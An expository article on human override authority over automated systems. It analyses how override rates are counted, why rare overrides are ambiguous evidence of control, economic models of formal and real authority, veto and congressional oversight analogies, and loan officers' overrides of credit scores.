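# Human override authority that is kept but rarely used

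## What an override is and how its use is counted

A loan officer can lend to an applicant whom a credit score would turn away, a pilot can take an airliner back from its autopilot, and a trader can halt an algorithm that is trading shares. All three have the right to overrule a machine, but they have very different amounts of time to do it. A loan application can wait days or weeks while the officer asks for another payslip. A pilot whose aircraft has begun to bank the wrong way may have only seconds. The trader's algorithm places and cancels orders in milliseconds or less, so by the time the trader notices something odd on the screen, the trades are over.

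Many automated systems give a person the right to override them. Regulators require this right, buyers ask for it in contracts, and having someone who can step in is often part of the argument for using the system at all. In many of these jobs, though, the person rarely steps in. Sometimes this is because the system is good at the task, but sometimes the person lacks the time, the information or any reason to object, and would let a bad output through as readily as a good one. This raises the questions of when human control is only formal and how anyone could tell.

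### Authority on paper and in practice

An *override* is a human decision that replaces, reverses or stops what an automated system recommended or was doing. The definition is broad because industries use the word differently. Lenders, for example, distinguish high-side overrides (refusing an applicant whose score qualifies) from low-side overrides (accepting one whose score does not), as the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, explains.

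Override has a much narrower official meaning in aviation. In the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US aviation regulator's guidance on certifying autopilots, a crew overrides the autopilot when it acts to "prevent, oppose, or alter" what the autopilot is doing without first disengaging it. A pilot who pulls the control column against the autopilot has overridden it, unless they pressed the disconnect button first. A count of overrides in this sense would therefore miss every takeover that began with the button. Counting all disconnections would include too much, because pilots also switch the autopilot off at a planned point to land by hand, when they have no objection to what it is doing. A separate term, *corrective override*, is therefore useful for an override made when the system was in fact wrong.

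A person can have the right to override a decision without controlling the result. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. They pointed out that a superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but one who knows little about the matter does better to approve the proposal than to risk picking something worse. The subordinate then in effect makes the decision. Aghion and Tirole were writing about employees, who have interests of their own, while a credit score has none. The gap in information still applies to machines, as do two of the pressures the paper lists, overload and urgency. A person's real authority over a machine depends on what that person knows, how long they have to act, and what they stand to lose by acting.

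*Nominal control*, at the far end, is formal authority that would not change the outcome even when the system is wrong. Writers on AI have other names for it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, separates "ceremonial" review, meaning sign-off, from "substantive" review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. In their view, to intervene, a person must both understand that something is wrong and have enough causal influence to act on it. A person with only one of these has no real authority over the output.

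The same person can have real control over some decisions and only nominal control over others. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, includes a case study of a recruitment tool that grades job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score. In practice, the manager reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button each time. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

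The ICO's approach is based mainly on how the person handles the case, whereas the definition of nominal control depends on what would have happened had the machine been wrong. These two tests can give different results. A manager who read every red file carefully but still agreed with the score, even when it was wrong, would probably satisfy the regulator, but the rejected candidates would be no better off.

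### Approving, taking over, stopping

The right to overrule takes three main forms. A person may have to approve an output before it takes effect, be able to veto it or take over while the system is acting, or be able to shut the system down.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the power to approve to a gate and the power to veto to a switch. The two differ in what happens when the human does nothing. A loan that needs an officer's signature isn't issued if the officer goes home, but an aircraft on autopilot keeps flying if the pilot looks away. An older scale of automation, which ranks systems by how much the machine does alone, puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step hides a difference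 in kind, and they are right when it comes to counting overrides. Approval produces a record of every case, while a veto is recorded only when someone uses it, so a log with no vetoes can look the same whether the human was paying close attention or daydreaming.

A gate may involve little thought, however. In Baum and Laux's scheme, a compulsory sign-off remains a gate "however routine" it has become, because the scheme describes a person's causal position, whether or not they do anything useful there. For example, many AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf, ask permission before acting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

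Stopping is the bluntest of the three. In Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, one provision covers the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and the next covers a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". A stop also blocks the good outputs that would have followed, and the safe state may be hard to find. Loan applications can safely wait an afternoon while someone repairs the scoring software. But an aircraft in flight still needs someone to fly it, and a trading algorithm halted halfway through a large order leaves its owner holding whatever it had bought.

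One person can hold different rights over different parts of the same machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to interfere. The driver may still be able to adjust how sensitive the brakes are. Baum and Laux regard such advance limits as a form of human control, provided that people can revise them based on how the system behaves. Setting a limit in advance does not count as an override, because it does not overrule a particular output, but changing the limit midway because the system is doing something wrong does count.

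Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London stock exchange messages to study races in which several firms try to take or cancel the same out-of-date price. They found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports gaps of the same order of magnitude between transactions on the US futures exchange CME. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to anything, which is at least 20,000 times as long. A trader therefore cannot veto an order during such a race, and any override can apply only to later orders.

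The *intervention window* is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the point after which intervening no longer helps. Designers can widen it. In its guidance, the FAA asks for an alert when the autopilot is struggling to hold the aircraft steady, for instance because of uneven ice on the wings, so that the crew has its hands on the controls before the autopilot disconnects. The FAA calls this "bark before bite". The underlying US regulation, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), limits the hazards that an autopilot malfunction may create, assuming that the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time", so whether an autopilot counts as safe depends partly on how fast the pilot will override it.

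### Twenty overrides, three rates

An *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of occasions on which an override was possible. Overrides are usually easy to count, but counting the occasions requires deciding what qualifies as one, and that decision can change the rate by a factor of two hundred.

A hypothetical lender's system makes 10,000 decisions in a month. An employee examines 200 of them and overrides 20. The system is later found to have been wrong in 50 of the 10,000, including all 20 that were overridden. The overrides are 0.2% of all decisions, 10% of the decisions the employee examined, and 40% of the decisions the system got wrong. A manager who wanted to show that the system rarely needs correcting would quote the first figure, and one who wanted to show that the staff are alert would quote the second or third. All three figures are correct, but each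 can be interpreted only if its denominator is given.

The right denominator depends on which files the employee could have overridden. If the employee could inspect any of the 10,000 files, all of them count. If the software passed on only 200 and decided the rest itself, the employee had no authority, formal or real, over the other 9,800, and a rate based on 10,000 would wrongly imply that the lender had a person in control of them.

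How those 200 cases were chosen also matters. With 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, a random batch of 200 would contain one error on average, so an employee who made 20 overrides in such a batch would almost certainly have overturned many correct decisions. For all 20 overrides to be corrective, the selection must have favored doubtful cases. If exactly 20 of the errors were among the 200 cases, the employee caught every error they could have caught, and the other 30 got through because nobody reviewed them. Better case selection might catch some of those 30, but more training for the employee would not.

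Override rates are also hard to define for autopilots and trading algorithms, because they act continuously rather than case by case. If an algorithm sends a million orders in a day and a trader stops it once, the override rate is one in a million per order but 100% per trading day. For a pilot, the unit might be the flight, the hour with the autopilot engaged, or the warning that called for a response. Comparing a bank's rate per application with an airline's rate per flight hour is meaningless without first defining what counts as an opportunity to intervene in each.

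Of the invented lender's three denominators, the 50 wrong decisions are the most informative and the hardest to obtain. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the human stops. To calculate it, an organisation must know which outputs were wrong, including those that nobody questioned. Most organisations do not know this at the time and some never find out, so some testers insert errors of their own.

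### Two ways to get it wrong

The 40% figure also assumes that all 20 overrides were of wrong decisions, but people overrule correct outputs too. Someone with the power to override can err by failing to override a wrong output or by overriding a correct one. Research on AI advice, including *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), calls the first error over-reliance and the second under-reliance.

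Suppose that only 8 of the lender's 20 overrides were corrective and the other 12 replaced a sound decision with a bad one.

| | All 20 overrides corrective | 8 corrective, 12 mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides as a share of all 10,000 decisions | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Overrides as a share of the 200 examined | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate among the 50 wrong outputs | 40% | 16% |
| Wrong outputs let through | 30 | 42 |
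| Right outputs overturned | 0 | 12 |
| Bad decisions in the end | 30 | 54 |

Without overrides, the system would have made 50 bad decisions. In the right-hand column, the employee's overrides raise that total to 54, even though the override rate is the same.

An ordinary log cannot separate these cases, so some experiments record more than the final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme in which people give their own answer, see the machine's, and then decide. This shows whether people who were right at first abandon their answer when the machine is wrong, and whether people who were wrong at first accept the correction when the machine is right. The scheme isolates the machine's influence on the person, but it defines over-reliance more narrowly than everyday usage does. It leaves out people who were wrong from the start and had the machine agree with them, even though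 such errors can also lead to a borrower being wrongly rejected.

Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who acts on slight suspicion will catch more wrong outputs but also spoil more right ones, while one who waits for near-certainty will do the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better information or more skill in interpreting it.

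When the machine is seldom wrong, even a skilled reviewer can do net harm. Suppose a reviewer checks all 10,000 of the lender's decisions, spots 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 1% of the right ones. That reviewer corrects 45 errors and introduces about 100. The review is worthwhile only if letting a wrong decision through does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as overturning a right one. In a cockpit it may well do far more. In consumer lending the balance is less obvious, and authorities have worried about both kinds of error. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which regulates US national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found in banks' use of credit scores, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the machine.

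## Why rare overrides are ambiguous evidence

Suppose a bank reports that its officers overrule the credit score on one application in a hundred. The score may be very good, or the officers may have stopped checking it, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone. Economists have explained why employers face the same problem in judging how much control they have over staff whose proposals they nearly always accept.

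### Approving without knowing

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal hires an agent to find a project and carry it out. There are at least three candidate projects, which all look alike at first. Each project brings the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as useful experience or an easier job. Some are so bad that neither party would risk choosing a project at random.

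Both then decide how much effort to put into studying the candidates. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal chooses the project she likes best. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed agent proposes, and if neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead. The expected payoffs are:

Principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

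Agent: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

B is the principal's profit from her favorite project, and α is the share of that profit she can expect if the agent's favorite goes ahead instead. Likewise, b is the agent's benefit from his own favorite, and β is the share of it he can expect from hers. The last term in each line is the cost of effort, which rises at an increasing rate. In the principal's line, E·B covers the cases where she is informed and her favorite project goes ahead. The middle term covers the cases where she is uninformed, the agent is informed, and she approves his proposal.

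In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and the principal earns B from one and nothing from the other. Both parties prefer the same project with probability α, so an informed principal would reject a share 1 − α of proposals.

A machine can replace the agent in the model with one adjustment. An uninformed agent proposes nothing, but scoring software may return a number for an applicant even when the data behind it are thin. The simplest adjustment is to set e at 1 and count errors caused by thin data as part of the disagreement. A reviewer who is informed 5% of the time and works with a machine that is right 80% of the time then gets 0.05B + 0.95 × 0.8B, or 0.81B, compared with B under full attention. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer gets about 0.99B, and full attention would add less than 1% of B, before accounting for the effort it takes.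 A reviewer with other work to do could sensibly spend the time elsewhere.

Blind approval is fairly safe in this model because the worst project an informed agent proposes earns the principal nothing. A machine's wrong output can cause a loss. If a right output gains B and a wrong one loses L, approving blindly beats refusing blindly only when αB is greater than (1 − α)L. At 99% agreement (α = 0.99), blind approval is better only if a wrong output loses less than 99 times what a right one gains. At 80% agreement, the limit is four times.

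### One rate, many explanations

In this model, an override happens only when the reviewer is informed and disagrees. If the machine always proposes something, the override rate per proposal is therefore E × (1 − α). A rate of 1% fits any of the following cases, and many others between them.

| Reviewer informed (E) | Proposals an informed reviewer would reject (1 − α) | Override rate per proposal | Bad proposals let through, per 100 proposals |
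|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 19 |

The first and last reviewers log the same number of overrides, even though the first stops every bad proposal and the last lets 19 in every 20 through. Economists call this an identification problem, because there is only one measurement for two unknowns: how often reviewers are informed and how often they disagree with a proposal. The override rate gives only a minimum for each. If reviewers override 1% of proposals, they must be informed at least 1% of the time and disagree with at least 1% of what they see.

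Tracking the override rate over time does not solve the problem, because reviewers check less as proposals improve. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal studies the projects until the marginal cost of attention equals its marginal benefit, (1 − αe)B, where α is the chance that the agent's proposal is good for her and e is the chance that the agent has one to make. Suppose the machine always proposes (e = 1) and attention costs ½B·E², where E is the share of bad proposals the reviewer catches. Her best choice of E is 1 − α, so the override rate is (1 − α)². If an update cuts bad proposals from 20% to 10%, the override rate falls from 4% to 1%. The machine has become twice as good, but a manager might conclude from the override rate that it had become four times as good. The reviewer now catches 10% of its errors instead of 20%, so the errors that get through fall only from 16 to 9 per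 100 proposals.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to an AI and a human employee and found a similar effect. The employee's effort falls as the AI gets better, whichever of them has the final say, and it is lower when the AI has it. In one worked case, the AI decides whenever it finds the answer, and the employee's effort matters only when it doesn't. If the employee fully shares the employer's aims, their formulas imply that an AI that finds the answer half the time leaves the employer with three quarters of what the employee would have delivered alone, because the employee's effort halves and the AI does not make up the difference. Real employees may not adjust so precisely, but the result is a reason to doubt that a reviewer's attention stays fixed while the machine improves.

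A known change in the error rate would distinguish between the explanations, provided the reviewer did not expect it. Suppose a faulty update makes four more proposals in every hundred wrong. A fully attentive reviewer's override rate would rise from 1% to 5%, while that of a reviewer who is informed 5% of the time would rise from 1% to 1.2%. Dividing the rise in overrides by the rise in errors gives E. Testing reviewers with planted errors is based on the same idea.

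### When it is best never to override

In the model, an informed reviewer knows the right answer for certain. Real reviewers have suspicions, some of them mistaken, and have to decide which to act on.

Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and its output alarms the reviewer in 70% of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones. The odds that an alarm is justified are 0.02 × 0.70 to 0.98 × 0.05, or 1 to 3.5. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.2% and the reviewer's skill stays the same, the odds drop to about 1 to 36.

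| Per 10,000 outputs | Machine wrong in 2% | Machine wrong in 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that raise an alarm | 140 | 14 |
| Right outputs that raise an alarm | 490 | 499 |
| Bad results if the reviewer acts on every alarm | 550 | 505 |
| Bad results if the reviewer never overrides | 200 | 20 |

The reviewer should act on an alarm when the odds that it is right, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a missed error to the harm from a mistaken override, exceed one. That ratio has to be more than 3.5 with the less accurate machine and more than about 36 with the better one. If the two harms are equal, acting on these alarms is worthwhile only when the machine is wrong in more than one case in fifteen. Never overriding is the best policy when even the strongest evidence the reviewer could get falls short of the required odds.

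A reviewer can notice 70% of the machine's errors, correctly decide never to override it, and leave the same empty log as someone who never opened the files. The reviewer's control is still nominal, but they are not to blame, because using the override authority the organisation gave them would do harm.

Stronger evidence can justify an override even when it is rare. For example, a recorded income with an extra zero might appear in 10% of wrong outputs but in only one right output in 10,000. With the better machine, which makes about 20 errors per 10,000 outputs, the odds are about 2 to 1 that an output with this sign is wrong. If overriding a right output does as much harm as missing an error, the reviewer should act on this sign and ignore the vaguer ones. The reviewer would then make about three overrides per 10,000 outputs, two of them corrective. This override rate of 0.03% would be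 exactly right for this reviewer, although 18 of the 20 errors would still get through.

Reviewers who have time can also treat a weak alarm as a reason to look again. If a second look always settled the question, the reviewer would need 4.5 checks to find each error with the less accurate machine and about 37 with the more accurate one. A loan officer has time for such checks, but a pilot may have to decide on the first alarm.

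When someone can override only a few times, even a well-founded override may be worth saving for a later case. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can depart from the official recommendation only a limited number of times, because places are scarce or managers object. The caseworker does best by overriding only when the gain is at least as large as the expected value of keeping that override for later.

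Pokharel and colleagues prove that the best rate of overriding does not depend on how large the gains are. If every gain were a thousand times as large, waiting would also be worth a thousand times as much, so the caseworker would override just as often. The best rate does depend on how the gains are spread. It is lower when a few cases offer far larger gains than the rest, because they are worth waiting for, than when most gains are similar. A low rate therefore doesn't show that little was at stake in the cases the caseworker let pass.

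Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis, comparing caseworkers' decisions with a rule reconstructed from the data. Caseworkers departed from the rule more often when recent exits had freed places, on Mondays, and early in the fiscal year. The researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. Still, the findings suggest that override rates can rise and fall for reasons unrelated to how good the recommendations are.

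Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can stop a project once it has started, but has to give something up to do so. She lets small disagreements go and steps in when the loss from letting the project continue would be large. A superior with many subordinates may also hold back in minor matters so that they keep putting effort into their proposals. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping because she knows what she is letting through, but a count of her interventions would not show the difference.

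### Powers that work without being used

People who make proposals may shape them around what they expect the overseer to reject. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. A power can therefore have a large effect even if no one ever uses it.

The US president's veto is the best-studied case. Suppose Congress wants to spend $100 billion on a program and the president will sign a bill for up to $60 billion. If Congress knows this, it sends a $60 billion bill and the president signs it. No veto appears in the record, but the veto power has cut the program by $40 billion. In this simple setting, a veto happens only if Congress misjudges what the president will accept, so the number of vetoes depends partly on how often Congress makes that mistake.

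*The Presidential Veto*, Cameron's review of research on the subject, reports that presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. For very important bills passed when the president's opponents controlled Congress, the share was as high as 20%. Most vetoes in American history concerned trivial bills. In the same month, Harry Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, a major labor law, and a bill for the relief of a single child's guardian. A simple count gives both vetoes the same weight. A high count is not a sign of strength. Gerald Ford used the veto heavily because he faced huge opposing majorities and had few other ways to influence legislation.

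Cameron found direct evidence that vetoes and veto threats change policy. When Congress passed a vetoed bill again, its content had often shifted toward the president's position, and Congress often compromised after a threat. The effect on bills that drew neither is much harder to measure, because every president has had the veto and there is no president without it for comparison. Cameron therefore regards the veto's overall effect on legislation as an open question.

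In 1982, Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* made the same kind of argument about Congress and the agencies it oversees. Critics had concluded that the agencies were out of control because hearings were rare, reviews of budgets and appointments were perfunctory, and members knew little about what agencies did. Weingast and Moran replied that Congress could reward agencies through their budgets, influence who ran them, and keep hearings as a punishment, a "club behind the door". The better this threat worked, the less often Congress would need to carry it out. They accepted that hearings could be rare whether or not Congress controlled the agencies, so they looked for other evidence.

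They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law and had a reputation in the late 1970s as the classic runaway agency. They used a liberal campaign group's ratings to measure the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC, and compared these views with the kinds of cases the agency brought from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee favored consumer activism, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer credit law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses. Nearly all of the subcommittee's members changed after the 1976 election. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In the famous clash of 1979, the new members punished the FTC for policies that their predecessors had encouraged.

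This is better evidence than a count of hearings because it shows that the agency's work changed with its overseers' wishes, but it does not show that fear of punishment caused the change. The FTC's chairman from 1977 had been chief of staff of the Senate committee to which the subcommittee belonged, and he may simply have shared the old members' views. Weingast and Moran would count his appointment as a form of control. However, appointing someone who already agrees with the overseers is different from threatening him, and it can fail once the overseers change.

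### The same silence without control

The political scientist Terry Moe was unconvinced by arguments that Congress holds few hearings because its threats keep agencies in line. Whittington and Carpenter quote him in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* as writing that control of this kind "does not necessarily tell us much about why agencies behave as they do". Hearings could also be rare because Congress has no influence. If both frequent and rare hearings count as evidence of control, no number of hearings could count against the theory.

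Whittington and Carpenter attribute one case of congressional silence to weakness. Presidents created many US intelligence agencies by directive, with little guidance from Congress. Legislators found it very hard to monitor these agencies because the work was secret and they got only occasional briefings on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E, the probability that the overseer is informed, was close to zero.

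An overseer can get outcomes that suit it without controlling the decisions. Around 1900, the US Post Office gave Republicans in competitive districts 11 times as many rural delivery routes as Democrats in such districts. The political scientists Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald took this as decisive evidence that Congress was behind the program. Whittington and Carpenter point out that the Republican presidents of the time wanted to protect those seats just as much, and that the Post Office, which decided where the routes went, was part of the executive branch. Similarly, when a lender's credit score happens to match its officers' judgment, the two would match even if the officers had no say.

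Overrides can also be rare because the two sides agree. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that legislatures have the strongest incentive to oversee the executive when the two disagree about policy. Agreement, deterrence and lack of control all lead to few interventions, but a change in the overseer's position should have a different effect in each case.

| Why the overseer rarely steps in | If the overseer's aims change | If the overseer loses the power |
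|---|---|---|
| Both sides want the same thing | Interventions begin | Little changes |
| The other side fears intervention | Proposals change, perhaps after a clash | Proposals drift toward what their makers prefer |
| The overseer has no influence | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Weingast and Moran's study of the FTC is close to a test of the middle column. The last column is harder to observe, for the reason Cameron gives, but a company can sometimes observe it by removing the human from a random share of cases. Whittington and Carpenter credit the executive with power when its independent action was necessary for a change to occur, or for its timing or form. The equivalent question for an overseer who never steps in is whether the system would have behaved differently if nobody could have stopped it.

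### What deterrence needs from the people behind a machine

Credit-scoring software computes the same score whether or not a loan officer is likely to overrule it, unless someone retrains it on the officer's past decisions. A rarely used override can therefore deter only the people who design the system, set its limits or choose when to run it.

Override authority can deter people only if they hear about overrides and lose something by them. Feinstein makes a similar point in *Congress in the Administrative State* about congressional hearings, which have force because of an implicit threat of sanctions. Suppose a bank's software vendor can save $10,000 by skipping a test, and skipping it leads to one serious error. If the bank officer reviewing the software's output has a 5% chance of catching the error, the vendor has a financial reason to run the test only if being caught would cost it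 more than $200,000. If the bank never tells the vendor about its officers' overrides, or pays the same fee regardless, no amount of attention by the officers will deter the vendor.

The designers also have to know what the reviewer would object to and be able to change the system in time. Weingast and Moran partly blame the FTC's clash with its new overseers on the many proceedings already under way, which the agency could not drop at once. A company that updates its model once a year may be just as slow to respond.

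Deterrence also tends to undermine itself. If the threat of being overridden leads designers to improve the system's outputs, the reviewer finds less to correct and gains less and less from checking. Once the reviewer stops checking, the threat no longer deters the designers. Deterrence lasts only if some checking continues however little it finds, for instance because the organisation requires a fixed number of random inspections. An organisation that says its override power works by deterrence should therefore be able to show that this checking takes place, even if it has no record of overrides.

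Even when the threat of an override deters designers, it may push them in the wrong direction. It gives them a reason to avoid outputs the reviewer would reject, and those outputs are not always wrong. If loan officers notice odd-looking approvals but cannot spot unfair refusals, a vendor who wants fewer overrides will fix the approvals first. Operators can lower the count more easily by sending doubtful cases elsewhere. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts how often superiors overrule their staff must correct for self-censorship, because people do not make proposals they expect to be rejected. Some of those proposals may be good.

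A reviewer who cannot judge individual outputs may still have some influence. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who knows that one of the plausible projects would lose her money, but not which one. She can withhold approval until the agent shows that his proposal is not that project, provided she can verify what he shows her. Similarly, a bank could refuse to switch on a new scoring system until the vendor supplied test results that the bank could check for itself. The bank might then never override a score, even though its power to refuse had affected what the vendor built.

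## Loan officers and credit scores

Overrides are easier to count in lending than in flying or trading. Each application is a separate decision, the bank keeps both the score and the officer's verdict on file, and it eventually learns whether most of the loans it made were mistakes. US regulators also recommended standard formulas for override rates decades ago. Even so, a lender's override rate can change even if its officers' opinion of the applicants stays the same.

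### From application to tracking report

A credit score predicts how likely an applicant is to repay, based on how similar past borrowers behaved. The bank defines what counts as a good or bad account, and the model gives higher scores to applicants with better odds of having a good one. In an example from the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for national banks and their examiners, a score of 200 means 60 good accounts for every bad one.

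Managers then choose a cutoff. A bank willing to lend at odds of at least 60 good accounts to one bad would set it at 200. In the OCC's example, conditions worsen until a score of 200 means only 30 good accounts for every bad one. The model still ranks applicants correctly, so it remains valid by the usual test, but applicants at the cutoff are now about twice as likely to default as the bank intended. An officer who starts declining applicants just above 200 is correcting for this, and each refusal counts as a high-side override. If the bank raises the cutoff, the officer can refuse the same applicants and the refusals no longer count as overrides.

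Software often decides the clear cases. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities*, which the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, issued to its bank examiners in 2007, describes score ranges in which the system automatically approves or declines applicants. Other applications may go to a person for review. Some banks refer everyone whose score falls in a band around the cutoff, such as 190 to 210.

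The reviewer reads the file, perhaps asks for more documents, and decides. If the decision goes against the score, the reviewer enters a code for the reason. The OCC sorted overrides into three types by reason. A policy override applies a special rule that management has made for certain applications. An informational override relies on something the model leaves out, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override relies on "gut feeling". Policy overrides leave the officer the least discretion because management has already decided to overrule the score, for example by requiring officers to refuse a whole category of applicants.

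A tracking report then groups the overrides by reason, so that managers can check whether officers followed the rules and how the loans turned out. The OCC noted that a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months, so officers could approve bad risks for more than a year before a report showed it.

The report can also track repayment only for low-side overrides, because a high-side override creates no loan. The bank never learns whether a customer refused this way would have repaid, so officers who wrongly refuse good applicants can go on doing so without anyone noticing.

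### Two formulas and a gray area

The OCC recommended that banks measure the two kinds of override separately:

High-side override rate = applicants declined with scores above the cutoff ÷ all applicants with scores above the cutoff

Low-side override rate = applicants approved with scores below the cutoff ÷ all applicants with scores below the cutoff

The FDIC manual gives the same formulas and adds an overall rate, which divides all overrides by all applicants. This rate can hide a large difference between high-side and low-side overrides. At a bank with 900 applicants above the cutoff and 100 below it, officers might decline 9 of the first group and approve 50 of the second. The overall rate would be 5.9%, which makes the officers look fairly deferential. But the high-side rate would be 1% and the low-side rate 50%, meaning the officers almost always accept a score that favors the applicant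 and override half of those that don't.

Referral bands make overrides harder to count. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank whose referral band covers credit scores from 190 to 210. Of these applicants, 600 score above the band, 200 inside it and 200 below it. Officers decline 12 of the people above the band and approve 100 of those inside it and 10 of those below it.

| | Band left out of the count | Top of the band (210) used as the cutoff |
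|---|---|---|
| High-side override rate | 12 of 600, or 2% | 12 of 600, or 2% |
| Low-side override rate | 10 of 200, or 5% | 110 of 400, or 27.5% |

Banks commonly left the gray-area band of scores out of their override rates. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the cutoff, partly because decisions within the band help show how well the score assesses marginal applicants. Leaving the band out also makes the override rate easy to manipulate, since a bank can lower the rate by widening the band.

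The OCC's method counts approving someone with a score of 205 as an override, even if the software makes no recommendation inside the band and the officer has overruled nothing. It also leaves out denials inside the band, so an officer who approves half the people there adds 100 overrides to the count, while one who declines them all adds none, although both used the same discretion. A bank could avoid these problems by reporting its decisions inside the band on a separate line.

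### How many overrides are too many

In 1997, the OCC told banks to set their own maximum override rates and noted that the manual supplied with a purchased model would suggest a reasonable level. It also warned that excessive overrides would defeat the purpose, writing that they negate "the use of scoring models". A bank that buys a model to judge every applicant by the same standard gains little from it if loan officers keep applying their own standards.

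The OCC considered whether overrides were excessive based on the type of loan, whether the bank used the score to make decisions or only to inform them, and how recently the bank had moved from human judgment to scoring. It accepted that overrides might rise for a while after such a change, until staff had reasonable confidence in the new system. Banks were then to phase out any kind of override they could not show to be effective.

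Bankers still wanted a numerical threshold. A reader asked Compliance Action (1999), a periodical on bank compliance, whether examiners looked for discrimination once overrides passed 10%. It replied that the "word on the street" supported this, at least for the OCC, but that the figure was not in the written examination procedures and could change quickly. It advised lenders to audit themselves at 5% or less. The 10% rule was therefore hearsay about how examiners worked and had no legal force. It also had no stated denominator, so the bank with an overall rate of 5.9% and a low-side rate of 50% would pass or fail depending on which rate the examiner used.

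Examiners worried about discrimination because an override treats two people with the same score differently. They compared applicants whom officers had approved despite low scores with rejected applicants from a protected group who had similar scores. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of views on credit scoring in mortgage lending, the researcher Dan Immergluck cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender had favored non-minority applicants when overriding scores. Overrides could break the law in this way even if they improved a bank's profits.

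Very few overrides could also attract attention. The FDIC's manual lists "extremely low or non-existent exception volumes" among the signs that may call for follow-up, alongside high or rising ones. An exception is a loan the bank approved against its lending policy or underwriting guidelines, and low-side overrides can count as exceptions. A lack of exceptions may mean that the policy is too vague for any loan to break it. But according to the manual, exceptions should also be rare when software makes the decisions, so an examiner who finds none still has to read the policy.

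Sometimes the law removes the right to override. The FDIC's manual gives the example of a bank that sends credit card offers to people with scores of at least 700. If a customer's score falls from 780 to 704 before the bank checks it again, US law still requires the bank to issue the card. A low rate of high-side overrides (rejections of people who score above the cutoff) among such customers shows only that the bank had promised to lend to them.

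Compliance Action also proposed a test of loan officers' judgment. If an unusually large share of a bank's problem loans were ones that the score would have rejected, it argued, the bank had "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". That result would be evidence that the score works, but it wouldn't show that the officers' judgment is poor. Suppose 5% of borrowers above the cutoff default, 15% of applicants below it would default, and officers approve a group from below the cutoff of whom 8% default. Those loans would be overrepresented among the bad ones, even though the officers had chosen much better than chance. The bank couldn't see how well they had chosen, because it turned away most applicants below the cutoff and so can't observe the 15% rate.

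### How the overridden loans performed

*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) examined more than a million loan applications to German savings banks. It found that loan officers used discretion widely, especially for existing customers and people of medium credit quality. For customers with no credit history, many of them young, officers relied mainly on soft information, which is hard to enter into a form, such as impressions of the person. For other customers, they relied mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of an existing credit line.

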